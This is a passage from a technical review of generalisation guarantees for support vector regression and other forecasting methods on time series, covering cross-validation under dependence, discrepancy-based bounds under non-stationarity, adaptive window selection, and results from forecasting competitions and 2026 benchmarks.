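*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that random splits can be valid even for time series, provided that the model is purely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the series only from its own lags, and that its errors are uncorrelated. The errors can be uncorrelated when the model is flexible enough to include a more appropriate one as a special case, as machine learning methods often are.

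The first-order autoregression shows why the condition helps. Later lag vectors contain the target of an omitted pair, but the noise in the targets paired with those vectors is unrelated to the noise in the omitted target. To a first approximation, the fitted function therefore does not depend on the noise at the test point, and its test error is a fair measure of its risk.

If the model has too few lags, neighbouring errors resemble each other, and a flexible function can predict the error at a test point from the errors on either side. Overlapping targets have the same effect. For example, ten-day returns that start one day apart share nine days. On pure noise, Li reports a correlation between forecasts and outcomes of 0.32 with shuffled fivefold cross-validation, but only 0.004 when the five folds were contiguous blocks.

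A forecaster can check part of the condition by looking for autocorrelation in the errors. The condition also makes the random splits used by Gupta and colleagues easier to defend, since their functions used only lagged prices. But their prices were not stationary, and the simulations that support ordinary cross-validation used stationary series.

### Tests on real series

Real series are less favourable to cross-validation than artificial ones. In *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues applied ten schemes for estimating error to the first 70 per cent of each of 53 real series, then compared the estimates with the actual error on the rest. Schemes that kept the time order ranked better for all three models tested (a neural network, a decision tree and a regularised linear model), although the differences were not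 statistically significant. On stationary artificial series, cross-validation did about as well as the ordered schemes.

Ordinary cross-validation tended to underestimate the errors on the real series. For the decision tree, the median difference between estimated and actual root mean squared error was −0.126 with ordinary cross-validation and −0.015 with blocked cross-validation. These medians combine series in different units, so they are only a rough guide. Like a decision tree, SVR with a narrow Gaussian kernel can reproduce the targets of very similar training inputs.

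Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, extended the comparison to 62 real series and tested each for stationarity. They found that cross-validation can be used on stationary series, but that schemes that preserve time order give the most accurate estimates when a series has several sources of non-stationarity.

Choosing a model is a different task from estimating its error. The 2021 comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues tested how well validation schemes choose among 50 candidate models, including SVR with several kernels, on 3,111 series. The schemes picked the best model only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for a random choice, but the models they picked were nearly as accurate as the best one. The typical loss in accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.58 per cent, and it was largest for a single holdout.

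Ordinary cross-validation lost 0.32 per cent, close to the best schemes, although it had been the worst at estimating errors in an earlier comparison. As with a loose bound, an error shared by all candidates does not change their ranking. The choice of scheme mattered more on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations. Losses there were larger, from about 1.2 to 2.3 per cent, and a single holdout again did worst.

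### The guarantee that validation gives

Validation also provides a guarantee, which does not depend on capacity. If a forecaster tests a fitted function on m new independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its risk. With losses between 0 and 1, m = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, the risk is at most 0.039 above the test error. If the forecaster uses the same observations to choose the best of 400 combinations of settings, the union bound raises this margin to 0.067. The norm, the kernel and the number of support vectors do not affect the margin, so it is the same for SVR, a neural network or any other method.

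In rolling-origin evaluation, the guarantee does not require independence. Each forecast uses only earlier data, so its loss differs from the loss expected given the past by an amount that averages zero, whatever that past was. Li points out that inequalities for such sequences, known as martingale differences, apply without a mixing condition. The margins for 1,000 one-step forecasts are again 0.039 for one candidate and 0.067 for the best of 400. On the unit-variance series with the loss capped at 3, the margin of 0.067 becomes 0.20, compared with an SVR capacity term of 2.8 at μ = 50.

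The calculation is valid only if the forecaster fixes the 400 candidates before seeing the test results. A forecaster who adds settings in response to the scores needs a further test period.

Ordinary and blocked cross-validation lack this simple guarantee because they train on later data and reuse each observation in several fits. Lunde and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series*, note that cross-validation gives a single estimate of the risk rather than a bound, although they prove the estimate is consistent for suitable mixing series. They propose a bootstrap that repeatedly builds artificial training and test sets from randomly drawn blocks of the series and refits the model each time. The bound is the original training error plus the 95th percentile of the gap between test and training error.

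This avoids the worst-case reasoning that makes capacity bounds, in their words, "often extremely conservative". The mixing coefficients must fall fast enough, but their values need not be known. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of long series, and the proof requires a smooth loss. Least-squares autoregression qualifies even when the model is wrong, but SVR does not, because its loss has corners at ±ε.

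The rolling-origin guarantee is limited in a different way, because it covers only the dates tested. In the two-state series that rarely switches, the rule "always predict up" may pass a thousand tests in a row, each with an expected loss of about one in a million. It could then be wrong at almost every step after the next switch.

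## Series whose behaviour changes over time

The two-state series that rarely switches is stationary, so every rule has a single long-run error rate, even if it is hard to observe. In many real series, the expected loss of a rule f depends on the time step t and can be written R_t(f). Training error estimates the average of R₁(f), …, R_n(f), but the forecaster needs R_{n+1}(f). Premise 6, that the future follows the same distribution as the past, makes the two equal.

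### Four kinds of change

A trend is a steady movement in the level of a series, whereas a random walk has no preferred direction but spreads out over time. In a regime change, the rule linking past values to the next one switches at some date, and in gradual drift it changes slightly at every step. The table gives an example of each, with squared error as the loss and noise of variance 1 in every row except the first.

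| Change | Series | Forecast | Average expected loss, steps 1–100 | Expected loss, step 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | value t at step t | always 50.5 | 833 | 2,550 |
| Random walk | starts at 0 | always 0 | 50.5 | 101 |
| Regime change | 0.9 × last value + noise, then −0.9 × last value + noise from step 101 | 0.9 × last value | 1 | 18 |
| Gradual drift | (t/100) × input + noise, inputs of variance 1 | 0.5 × input | 1.08 | 1.26 |

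In every row the past average is too low, and estimating it more precisely would not help. The harm from the change also depends on which functions are considered. On the trend, the forecast "last value plus 1" has no loss at any step, and on the random walk, repeating the last value has an expected loss of 1 at every step. No such choice exists for the regime change, because a coefficient that suits the old regime is wrong in the new one.

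### A Gaussian kernel on a rising series

Suppose a series rises by 1 at each step and the forecaster trains SVR on the values 1 to 100, using one lag. The 99 training pairs have inputs from 1 to 99 and targets from 2 to 100. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 5 and a large enough C, SVR fits every target to within ε.

Later the series reaches 130, and the next value will be 131. Every training value is at least 30 away from the new input, so every kernel value is at most exp(−30²/50), which is below 0.00000002. The forecast is

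f(130) = Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, 130) + b,

and no coefficient can exceed C in size. Even with C = 1,000, the 99 kernel terms add up to less than 0.002. The forecast therefore falls back to the constant b. Because the training pairs lie symmetrically around the point (50, 51), b is 51, and the forecast misses by 80.

A linear kernel does much better here. With ε = 0.5 and C = 1, the flattest line inside the tube has a slope of 0.99 and predicts about 130.2. Its prediction would be much the same even if the trend had stopped at 100, so its success depends on the forecaster choosing a kernel that continues straight lines. Neither training error nor the norm could have justified that choice, because no training pair shows what happens above 100.

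### What differencing and detrending repair

Differencing replaces each value by its change from the previous one. The rising series becomes a series of ones, SVR predicts another 1, and adding this to 130 gives the correct forecast. A random walk becomes independent noise. In one-step forecasting, the error in the predicted change equals the error in the predicted level, so any bound for forecasts of the differenced series also holds for forecasts of the original.

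Detrending subtracts a fitted line or curve from the series. It suits a series that fluctuates around a fixed trend, but the forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue. A random walk still wanders after detrending, because its next step does not depend on the fitted line.

Neither method removes a change in how values depend on one another. In the regime-change example, the variance of the differences is 2/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.05, before the switch, and settles at 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, after it. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) note in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* that differencing does not always produce a stationary series. Yang (2003) points out in *Margin Variations in Support Vector Regression for the Stock Market Prediction* that making the training data stationary does not guarantee stationary test data. A forecaster who differences a price series and finds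 no sign of change in the training period has tested premise 6 only for that period.

### Risk on the observed path

Kuznetsov and Mohri drop both stationarity and mixing. They start by redefining risk as the expected loss at the next step given everything observed so far:

R_{n+1}(f | past) = E[ℓ(y_{n+1}, f(x_{n+1})) | Z₁, …, Z_n],

where Z_t is the pair observed at step t. For the rule "always predict up" in the two-state series, this risk is one in a million while the series is up, not the long-run 0.5. This is the quantity that matters to someone about to make a forecast.

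Past observations may differ in how relevant they are to the next one, so each gets a weight q_t. The weights usually sum to 1, and equal weights of 1/n give ordinary training error. The discrepancy measures how poorly the weighted past represents the next step:

disc(q) = sup_f { R_{n+1}(f | past) − Σ q_t E[ℓ(y_t, f(x_t)) | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1}] }.

The supremum is the largest gap for any function in the class. For independent pairs from one distribution, the discrepancy is zero. It is also zero on the rising series if the class contains only forecasts of the form "last value plus c", since each forecast's loss is the same at every step. A class of constant forecasts has a positive discrepancy on the same data. The discrepancy measures only changes that affect the losses of the functions in the class.

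The weights can reduce the discrepancy. Kuznetsov and Mohri describe a series that moves up or down by one, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Equal weights generally give a positive discrepancy, but it is zero if all the weight goes to past steps that began in the present state. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of observations, which is 1/Σq_t².

### The bound

The gap between the risk and the weighted training error has two parts. One is the difference between the expected loss at the next step and the weighted expected losses of the past, which is at most disc(q). The other is the difference between those expected losses and the losses that actually occurred. As in rolling-origin evaluation, this second part stays small for a single function without any mixing condition. Covering the whole class requires a measure of capacity. With probability at least 1 −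 η, for every function in the class,

R_{n+1}(f | past) ≤ Σ q_t ℓ(y_t, f(x_t)) + disc(q) + complexity term.

For a class of N functions with losses up to M, the complexity term is M√(2 ln(N/η) Σq_t²). With 400 functions, 1,000 equally weighted observations (q_t = 1/1,000), M = 1 and 95 per cent confidence (η = 0.05), the term is 0.13.

Infinite classes need sequential complexity. The proof for independent data relied on swapping single observations between two samples, but in a dependent series a swap changes the distribution of everything after it. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore arrange the possible inputs in a binary tree, in which each sign decides which branch the series takes next. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

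sup over trees of E[sup_f Σ q_t s_t f(x_t(s₁, …, s_{t−1}))],

where the s_t are random signs. It measures how well the class can match random signs when the inputs may react to earlier signs. They also define a count of distinct functions on trees drawn from the series itself. In one of their examples this count is 2, whereas the count for the worst tree is at least 2ⁿ.

The earlier calculation still works for a norm ball because each sign is independent of all earlier signs and of its own input. The complexity is at most Λκ√(Σq_t²). When the weights are equal, this bound is the same as for independent data.

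To pass from functions to losses, however, the theorem multiplies the complexity term by a factor that grows with a power of ln n. For absolute error with M = 1, this factor is about 125,000 at n = 10,000. Even for functions with norm at most 1, the proved complexity term is then more than 1,000 times the largest possible error. The bound shows what a forecast depends on, but for kernel methods it is as vacuous as the bounds computed earlier for real series.

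### Why some assumption about the future is unavoidable

Suppose two series have been identical so far, but the next value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Any method makes the same forecast p for both, with absolute errors of p and 1 − p, so it misses by at least 0.5 on one of them. A constant forecast of 0.5 misses by exactly 0.5 on both and needs no data. An error bound that held for every possible series could therefore guarantee nothing better than this constant forecast.

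In Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound, the discrepancy carries this difficulty, since it involves an expected loss at a step that nobody has observed. To estimate it, Kuznetsov and Mohri insert the average over the last s steps:

disc(q) ≤ (gap between the last s steps and the weighted past) + (gap between the next step and the last s steps).

One can estimate the gap between the last s steps and the weighted past from the data by finding the function whose average losses over the two differ most. The gap between the next step and the last s steps must be assumed to be small. If the conditional distribution moves by at most γ per step in total variation, this second gap is at most (s + 1)Mγ/2. With s = 20, M = 1 and γ = 0.001, that is about 0.01.

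A short recent period makes the assumption more plausible but the estimate less precise. With 400 functions, s = 20 and 1,000 observations, the margin of error in the estimated gap is about 0.94 on a scale where the largest loss is 1. A longer period reduces this margin, but the forecaster must then assume that nothing important changed during it.

Other theorems assume a different link between past and future. *Position* (2026), which argues that no single architecture suits all forecasting domains, relies on a 2014 theorem by Kuznetsov and Mohri which assumes that the series converges to a stationary distribution. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) assumes that the inputs may shift while the distribution of the target given the input stays fixed, and calls this appropriate for time series. The rising series satisfies that assumption, because the next value is always the input plus 1. SVR with a Gaussian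 kernel was still off by 80, because it had no training data near the new inputs. A fixed relation between input and target helps only if the past inputs cover the region where future inputs will fall.

*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) notes that, for independent drifting data, bounds based on discrepancy are meaningful only if the drift is limited or the discrepancy is small over some look-back window. Brock and Nagler (2026) show in *Beyond Discrepancy* that discrepancy can be too conservative, and they relate the error from drift to the movement of the best function in the class. Suppose a series' mean moves from 0 to 0.1 and the class contains all constants from −1 to 1. The expected squared loss of the constant −1 rises by 0.21, so the discrepancy is at least that large. But if a forecaster keeps predicting 0, the expected loss is only 0.01 higher than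 that of the new best constant. Likewise, if the noise grows, every function's expected loss rises even though the best function stays the same.

### A forecaster that chooses its own weights

Kuznetsov and Mohri turned their bound into an algorithm, the discrepancy-based forecaster. It chooses a kernel function and the weights together by minimising

Σ q_t [(y_t − f(x_t))² + d_t] + λ₁‖f‖² + λ₂‖q − v‖,

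where v is the vector of equal weights. The number d_t is the largest difference, over functions in the norm ball, between the squared loss at step t and the average squared loss over the last s steps. Steps that resemble the recent past have a small d_t and tend to receive more weight. In the experiments the algorithm alternated between solving a weighted kernel ridge regression for f and a linear program for q. It thus used squared error, though the authors mention that the ε-insensitive loss would work in a two-stage version.

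They compared the discrepancy-based forecaster with ARIMA, a standard family of linear forecasting models that includes differencing, on four artificial series of 3,000 values. Each value was a multiple of the previous one plus noise with standard deviation 0.05. Both methods trained on the whole series up to a given date, predicted the next 25 values, then moved forward 25 steps. The discrepancy-based forecaster used three lags and s = 20. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths. The noise alone contributes 2.5, so no method can average less than that.

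| How the coefficient behaves | True d_t | Estimated d_t | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0.9 to −0.9 and back | 3.14 | 3.74 | 5.72 |
| Falls steadily from 1 to −1 | 2.80 | 3.53 | 4.35 |
| Switches between −0.5 and 0.9 at random times | 3.28 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Stays at −0.5 | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.59 |

With estimated discrepancies, the algorithm beat ARIMA on the three changing series but did worse than ARIMA on the stationary one, where there is nothing to correct and reweighting only adds noise. No forecaster knows the true discrepancies, but the better results in the true-discrepancy column show how much accuracy is lost by estimating them.

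The algorithm had significantly lower errors than ARIMA on five of eight real series, which covered exchange rates, commodity prices and weather. The differences on the other three were not significant. The improvement was 78 per cent on silver prices and between 2 and 10 per cent on the other four series. The comparison does not show how much of this improvement came from the discrepancy itself, because ARIMA gave old and new observations equal weight in every fit. A version of ARIMA trained only on recent data might have closed part of the gap.

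### How much history to use

The simplest weighting gives equal weight to the last r observations and none to the rest. A short window leaves few data, and a long one includes data from distributions that no longer apply. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the standard form of this trade-off for classification with independent observations. If the discrepancy between consecutive distributions is at most Δ and the class has VC dimension h, the error is at most of the order

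√(h/r) + rΔ.

Take h = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, and leave out the constants.

| Window r | Error from limited data | Error from drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The best window is about 630, and the lowest sum is proportional to (hΔ)^(1/3). Barve and Long proved in 1996 that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by a constant factor. The rate does not depend on the length of the series, so under steady drift, collecting ten times as much history does not improve the guarantee. For a stationary series, every earlier bound tended to zero as the series grew. Halving the error requires drift that is eight times slower.

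Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, allowed for both drift and β-mixing. Their method trains on observations spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent, taken from a window that grows with time. If the total drift up to step T grows no faster than T^α, with α below 1, the average excess over the best function at each step tends to zero. With α = 0.5 and very fast mixing, the average excess falls only as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many observations. The forecaster must also know α and the mixing rate.

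Hanneke and Yang left open whether a method could work without prior knowledge of the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal showed that one can when the observations are independent. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest observation. At each stage, with a window of r observations, it finds the function whose average losses over the latest r and the latest 2r observations differ most. If the difference is less than four times the error expected from limited data, the algorithm doubles the window; otherwise it stops. The result is as good as that of the best window, up to a constant factor, and their lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

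The algorithm never estimates the drift and may miss a lot of it. With h = 10, r = 1,000 and the constants again taken as 1, the threshold is 0.4, so the window stops growing only if some function's average loss differs by more than 0.8 between the newer and the older thousand observations. The guarantee allows this because its constant is large. The method also requires computing the largest difference over the class, which is feasible for linear functions with a limited norm under squared loss but hard for many other classes.

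*The Window Dilemma* (2026) goes further and argues that drift is usually undetectable from the data stream alone. Because each observation may come from its own distribution, the result of any drift test depends on where the analyst divides the data into groups to compare. This is compatible with Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem, which guarantees a window nearly as good as the best one but does not determine whether or when the distribution changed.

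Some practical methods avoid fixing the window in advance. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares windows using a bootstrap threshold and recommends resampling whole blocks when the data are dependent. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) avoids an explicit window by using wavelets, which separate a signal into changes at different time scales.

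Validation faces the same trade-off, because old test periods may favour settings that no longer work. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) gives bounds for choosing a configuration using a sliding sequence of test periods. If all periods count equally, the bound rises to its trivial value as the record grows. Giving recent periods more weight helps when distributions keep moving apart. When old conditions return, as seasons and perhaps market crises do, the right weights depend on how the distribution changes over time, which the forecaster would have to know or estimate.

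### Regimes that arrive without warning

A window can adapt to a new regime only after some of it has been observed. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a market that alternates between calm and crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share p of the future, then for any function f

future risk − training-mixture risk = (p − π) × (risk in a crisis − risk in calm).

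Suppose a model wrongly predicts the direction of 45 per cent of moves in calm periods and 55 per cent in crises. If crises made up 20 per cent of the training data and make up 70 per cent of the next two years, its error rate rises by 5 percentage points. The forecaster can reduce this rise by choosing a model whose error rate differs less between calm periods and crises, but cannot control how much of the future is spent in crisis.

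Poudel extends this to a bound for mixing data by adding a complexity term based on an effective sample size. There is also a lower bound for the case where the training data contain no crisis but one occurs at the next step with probability p. Every method's worst-case excess risk is then at least p times the distance between the regimes, however many calm observations it has.

The empirical test used ten share indices from 2000 to 2025. Five models, none of them SVR, trained on eight years of data and predicted daily direction over the next two, which gave 84 separate windows. A penalty calculated from the crisis share that actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the gap. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both quantities include the difference in crisis shares as a factor. When Poudel calculated the penalty from the training data alone, the correlation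 was 0.084 and not significantly different from zero. A classifier could distinguish calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, so the difficulty was predicting how many crisis days would come.

### Giving recent observations more influence in SVR

Cao and Tay, whose 2003 article states the standard justification for SVR, did not rely on it alone. They regarded financial series as non-stationary and changed SVR so that recent observations count for more. With the training points numbered from the oldest, i = 1, to the newest, i = n, each has its own settings:

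Cᵢ = C · 2/(1 + exp(a − 2ai/n)),  εᵢ = ε · (1 + exp(b − 2bi/n))/2.

The method penalises errors on recent points more heavily and uses a narrower tube around them. At a = b = 0, the method is ordinary SVR. At a = b = 3, the newest point has a C about 20 times that of the oldest and a tube about one-twentieth as wide.

They tested the method on five futures contracts, predicting percentage price changes over five days. It forecast better than standard SVR and used fewer support vectors, largely because the rule gives old points wide tubes and few of them lie outside. Standard SVR did better than a neural network trained by backpropagation and about as well as a regularised radial basis function network, which also penalises complexity. The target was already a price change, so the improvement fits the observation that differencing does not remove every kind of change in a series' behaviour.

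Kuznetsov and Mohri's theory gives the rule for C partial support. The values Cᵢ add up to about Cn, so dividing by their sum turns them into weights q. Kuznetsov and Mohri prove a stability bound for SVR with any weights fixed in advance:

risk ≤ weighted training error + κ² max(q_t)/λ + disc(q) + 2M√(2 ln(2/η) Σq_t²).

In terms of C, the second term is 2κ² times the largest Cᵢ. With C = 1 and κ = 1, it is 2 for equal weights and 3.8 for a = 3. If targets and forecasts lie between 0 and 1, both values exceed the largest possible loss. Emphasising recent data increases this term and the last one, so it improves the guarantee only if it lowers the training error and the discrepancy by more. The bound also holds for weights that favour the oldest data, so the case for Cao and Tay's rule depends on the assumption that the recent past resembles the future more closely than the distant past does.

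The rule also limits how far older data can be discounted. As a grows, the weights approach 2C for the newer half of the data and zero for the older half, so the effective sample never falls below half the series. In the drift example, the best window was 630 observations, but with a history of 10,000 the rule could not reduce the effective sample below 5,000.

The rule for ε has less support. The bound assumes one loss function for all dates. Losses from different tubes can be compared by converting them to the loss of the narrowest tube, which adds at most εᵢ − ε_min for each point. Wider tubes for old data then make the bound larger unless they lower the weighted training loss by at least as much, and the bound gives no reason to widen a tube because an observation is old. The argument for matching the tube to the noise is better, because the ε that gives the most precise estimates under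 Gaussian noise is proportional to the noise's standard deviation. Yang set the width from a GARCH model of volatility and reported better predictions than standard SVR on the Nikkei 225, Dow Jones and FTSE 100 indices.

### Guarantees against arbitrary sequences

One kind of guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, because it promises something else. Suppose that a method updates its function f_t after every observation. Its regret after T steps is

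Σ ℓ(y_t, f_t(x_t)) − min_f Σ ℓ(y_t, f(x_t)),

its total loss minus that of the best single function chosen in hindsight. For functions with norm at most Λ and a loss whose slope never exceeds 1, such as SVR's, a standard result for online gradient descent limits the regret to Λκ√T. With Λ = 10, κ = 1 and T = 10,000, the average loss is within 0.1 of the best fixed function's, even if an opponent chooses every value after seeing the method's forecasts.

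The opponent can still make the forecasts useless by setting each target to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the forecast, so that the average absolute error is at least 0.5. The regret stays small because no constant forecast does much better over the whole sequence. Likewise, if a series changes regime halfway, the best fixed function may forecast both halves poorly. Mazzetto and Upfal mention work by Crammer and colleagues that bounds regret when the drift is limited, which brings back an assumption about the series.

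A regret bound also limits the total excess loss over past steps, not the loss at the next step. It applies to a method that keeps updating, so it does not cover SVR trained once on a fixed history, even though SVR uses the same loss and norm.

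## What forecasting tests show

None of the bounds examined so far usefully limits SVR's errors on a real series that changes over time, but SVR may still forecast well. If the standard claim is right, SVR should have smaller errors on new data than methods that minimise only training error. Forecasters can test this without relying on the theory, and have done so since 1997. Most of these tests compare complete methods, which differ in their inputs, tuning and family of functions as well as in their penalty, so smaller errors for SVR could have several causes.

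### The first experiments

*Predicting time series with support vector machines* (Müller, Smola and colleagues, including Vapnik, 1997) tested SVR on two series. One came from the Mackey–Glass equation, a deterministic rule that produces chaotic fluctuations, with normal or uniform noise added. The other was set D from the Santa Fe forecasting competition of the early 1990s, which came from a computer simulation whose parameters drifted slightly. The abstract reports that SVR improved on the best known result for set D by 29 per cent.

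In *Nonlinear prediction of chaotic time series using support vector machines*, Mukherjee, Osuna and Girosi (1997) tested SVR on chaotic series that others had already used to compare several methods. SVR predicted better than polynomials, rational functions, local polynomials, radial basis function networks and other neural networks.

These series suit a flexible method. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule, so its series is stationary once the system has settled down, and without added noise, enough lagged values determine the next value almost exactly. Even with the added noise and slight drift, the 1997 series are much closer to a fixed function of their past than daily share returns are. The consistency theorem of Steinwart and colleagues covers noisy observations of such systems, but it gives no reason to expect SVR to beat other flexible methods.

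The choice of comparison methods helps narrow down why SVR succeeded. Müller and colleagues compared it with radial basis function networks, which typically add up Gaussian bumps, as SVR with a Gaussian kernel does. The two methods can therefore form similar functions, but they place and weight the bumps differently. The experiments also used two losses for the support vector machine, the ε-insensitive loss and Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Huber's loss has no tube and does not generally give a sparse solution. In their abstract, Müller and colleagues credit the record to "the Support Vector approach", which covers both losses.

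Thissen, van Brakel and colleagues (2003), in *Using support vector machines for time series prediction*, compared SVR with ARMA, a linear statistical model, and with Elman networks, which feed their previous internal state back in as an input. They were interested in chemical processes, where a forecast can give early warning of a malfunction. Including a linear model matters because the best forecast of an ARMA series with Gaussian noise is linear. SVR can at best match that forecast, and if it beats a neural network on such a series, the reason may only be that the network overfitted.

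### A thousand business series

Business series are shorter and noisier than the chaotic ones. In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2010), Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues ran eight machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, a large forecasting contest whose results were published in 2000. Each series had between 81 and 126 values. They held back the last 18 values of each series and predicted each one a month ahead. They measured error with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. A forecast of 110 when the actual value is 100 has an error of 9.5 per cent.

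Ahmed and colleagues gave SVR a Gaussian kernel and between one and five lags. They fixed C at the largest target value and used tenfold cross-validation to choose among 35 combinations of ε and kernel width. An ordinary neural network was the most accurate of the eight methods, with an average error of 8.57 per cent against 9.96 per cent for SVR. The network was the best method on 36 per cent of the series, and SVR on 8 per cent.

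Forecasting papers draw this contrast between SVR and neural networks, but here the network won. Although its training minimised squared error with no penalty on the weights, cross-validation limited its capacity by choosing the number of hidden units, from zero (a linear model) to nine. Vapnik gave networks ordered by their number of hidden units as one example of nested classes. The winning method therefore also followed a version of SRM, with validation in place of the bound.

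Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, reused the same 1,045 series and added eight statistical methods and two more neural networks. Most of the statistical methods are simple. Exponential smoothing, for example, forecasts with a weighted average of past values that gives older values less weight. The version called ETS automatically selects among models with different kinds of trend and seasonality. Naive 2 repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. The table gives one-month-ahead results for some of the methods. Training error is the mean squared error as a percentage of the squared mean of the series.

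| Method | Training error, 2018 | Forecast error, 2018 | Forecast error, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.30 | 7.12% | – |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19% | – |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.38 | 7.25% | – |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17% | 10.27% |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.11 | 8.39% | 8.57% |
| Naive 2 | 3.66 | 8.58% | – |
| SVR | 2.11 | 8.88% | 9.96% |
| Gaussian process | 2.09 | 9.14% | 9.47% |
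| LSTM network | 1.84 | 11.67% | – |

SVR came third among the ten machine learning methods and eleventh among all 18. Its error was 25 per cent higher than ETS's and slightly higher than Naive 2's.

The training errors matter more for the standard claim than the ranking does. SVR fitted the training data more closely than any of the eight statistical methods but forecast worse than all of them, an outcome SRM is meant to prevent. One reason may be that the penalty was weak. With C at 1 and targets scaled between 0 and 1, the limit derived earlier for the capacity term is 2.8, which is far too high to be informative.

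Changes in the level of a series probably also contributed. Exponential smoothing adjusts to new levels, whereas forecasts from SVR with a Gaussian kernel move back towards a constant when the inputs leave the range of the training data. Makridakis and colleagues removed a linear trend where a test indicated one, but this does not remove irregular changes in level. The smoothing methods also have few parameters, which helps when there are only about a hundred months of data. The results therefore support limiting capacity when data are scarce, but not using SVR to do so.

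The comparison was not ideal for SVR. Makridakis and colleagues chose the preprocessing based on the ordinary neural network's results on the test months, then applied it to the other machine learning methods. They set ε to an estimate of the noise and did not tune C. They also caution that longer or more non-linear series might favour machine learning. SVR's error on the same test months fell from 9.96 to 8.88 per cent between the two studies, so differences in software, preprocessing and tuning affected its accuracy.

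Preprocessing can matter far more than that. When Ahmed and colleagues differenced the series first, SVR's error rose to 17.1 per cent, and those of the other seven methods rose to between 15 and 21 per cent. These figures are hard to explain, because Naive 2, which predicts no change apart from the season, had an error of about 8.6 per cent on the same months. All eight methods could have come close to that by learning to predict a change of zero.

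Weak comparisons are another reason for caution about reported wins. Makridakis and colleagues complain that most academic papers on machine learning forecasts do not compare them with simple statistical methods or even with a naive forecast. They began their own study after failing to obtain the information needed to replicate a paper that reported very accurate forecasts of share prices. SVR's error of 8.88 per cent is well below the LSTM's 11.67 but above the 7.25 of simple exponential smoothing, so a comparison with the neural network alone could make SVR look like an improvement.

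### Forecasting benchmarks in late 2026

*Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a review of the later forecasting competitions, finds a clear upward trend in machine learning's results, with an advantage over statistical methods in some areas. These newer comparisons do not usually use SVR to represent machine learning. Several use gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. *Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) includes two kinds of boosted tree, a deep network and two families of pretrained models, but not SVR. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) describes boosted trees and random forests as strong baselines for energy forecasting. SVR still appears in studies of single markets, such as Maaboudi and colleagues' work on oil prices.

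The strongest new alternatives to support vector regression are pretrained models, also called foundation models. Developers train such a network once on a large collection of series, and it then uses the recent values of a new series to forecast it without refitting. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides short-horizon tasks from the benchmark GIFT-Eval into eight groups. Across these groups, the errors of Google's TimesFM 3.0 were 30 to 49 per cent lower than those of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

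GIFT-Eval had 128 entries in September 2026, more than any other forecasting leaderboard. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) reports that automated agents that select or combine several forecasters for each series held all of the top ten places. The benchmark cannot distinguish the accuracy of TimesFM-3 from that of the leading entry.

In energy forecasting, the ranking of methods depends on the amount of training data. *EnergyBench* (2026) scores day-ahead forecasts for European power markets as they come in. Of five pretrained models that accept extra inputs such as weather forecasts, four had lower errors than boosted trees trained on 28 days of data, and the fifth matched the trees, even though the trees also received calendar data and more detailed weather forecasts. On days when boosted trees trained on two years of data also ran, their relative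 error was 0.293, compared with 0.322 for the 28-day version and 0.270 to 0.323 for the pretrained models.

*FETS Benchmark* describes a similar pattern in older work, where small models with carefully chosen inputs tend to do better on short histories. On six years of hourly Belgian electricity prices, however, a deep network had an error of 12.3 per cent, against 13.7 to 13.9 per cent for boosted trees. This fits Guyon and colleagues' definition of SRM as matching a model's capacity to the amount of data. Forecasters can do this just as well with boosted trees and deep networks as with SVR.

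Results on electricity load differ. In tests at several levels of the grid, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) found that Transformers, the type of network behind most pretrained models, outperformed established methods. For one university building, *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) found no clear difference in accuracy between TimesFM 3.0 and boosted trees, which took less than a second to fit. Comparisons on real data cannot explain why a model works, because the process that generated the series is unknown. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) therefore compares TimesFM-3 with classical models on simulated series.

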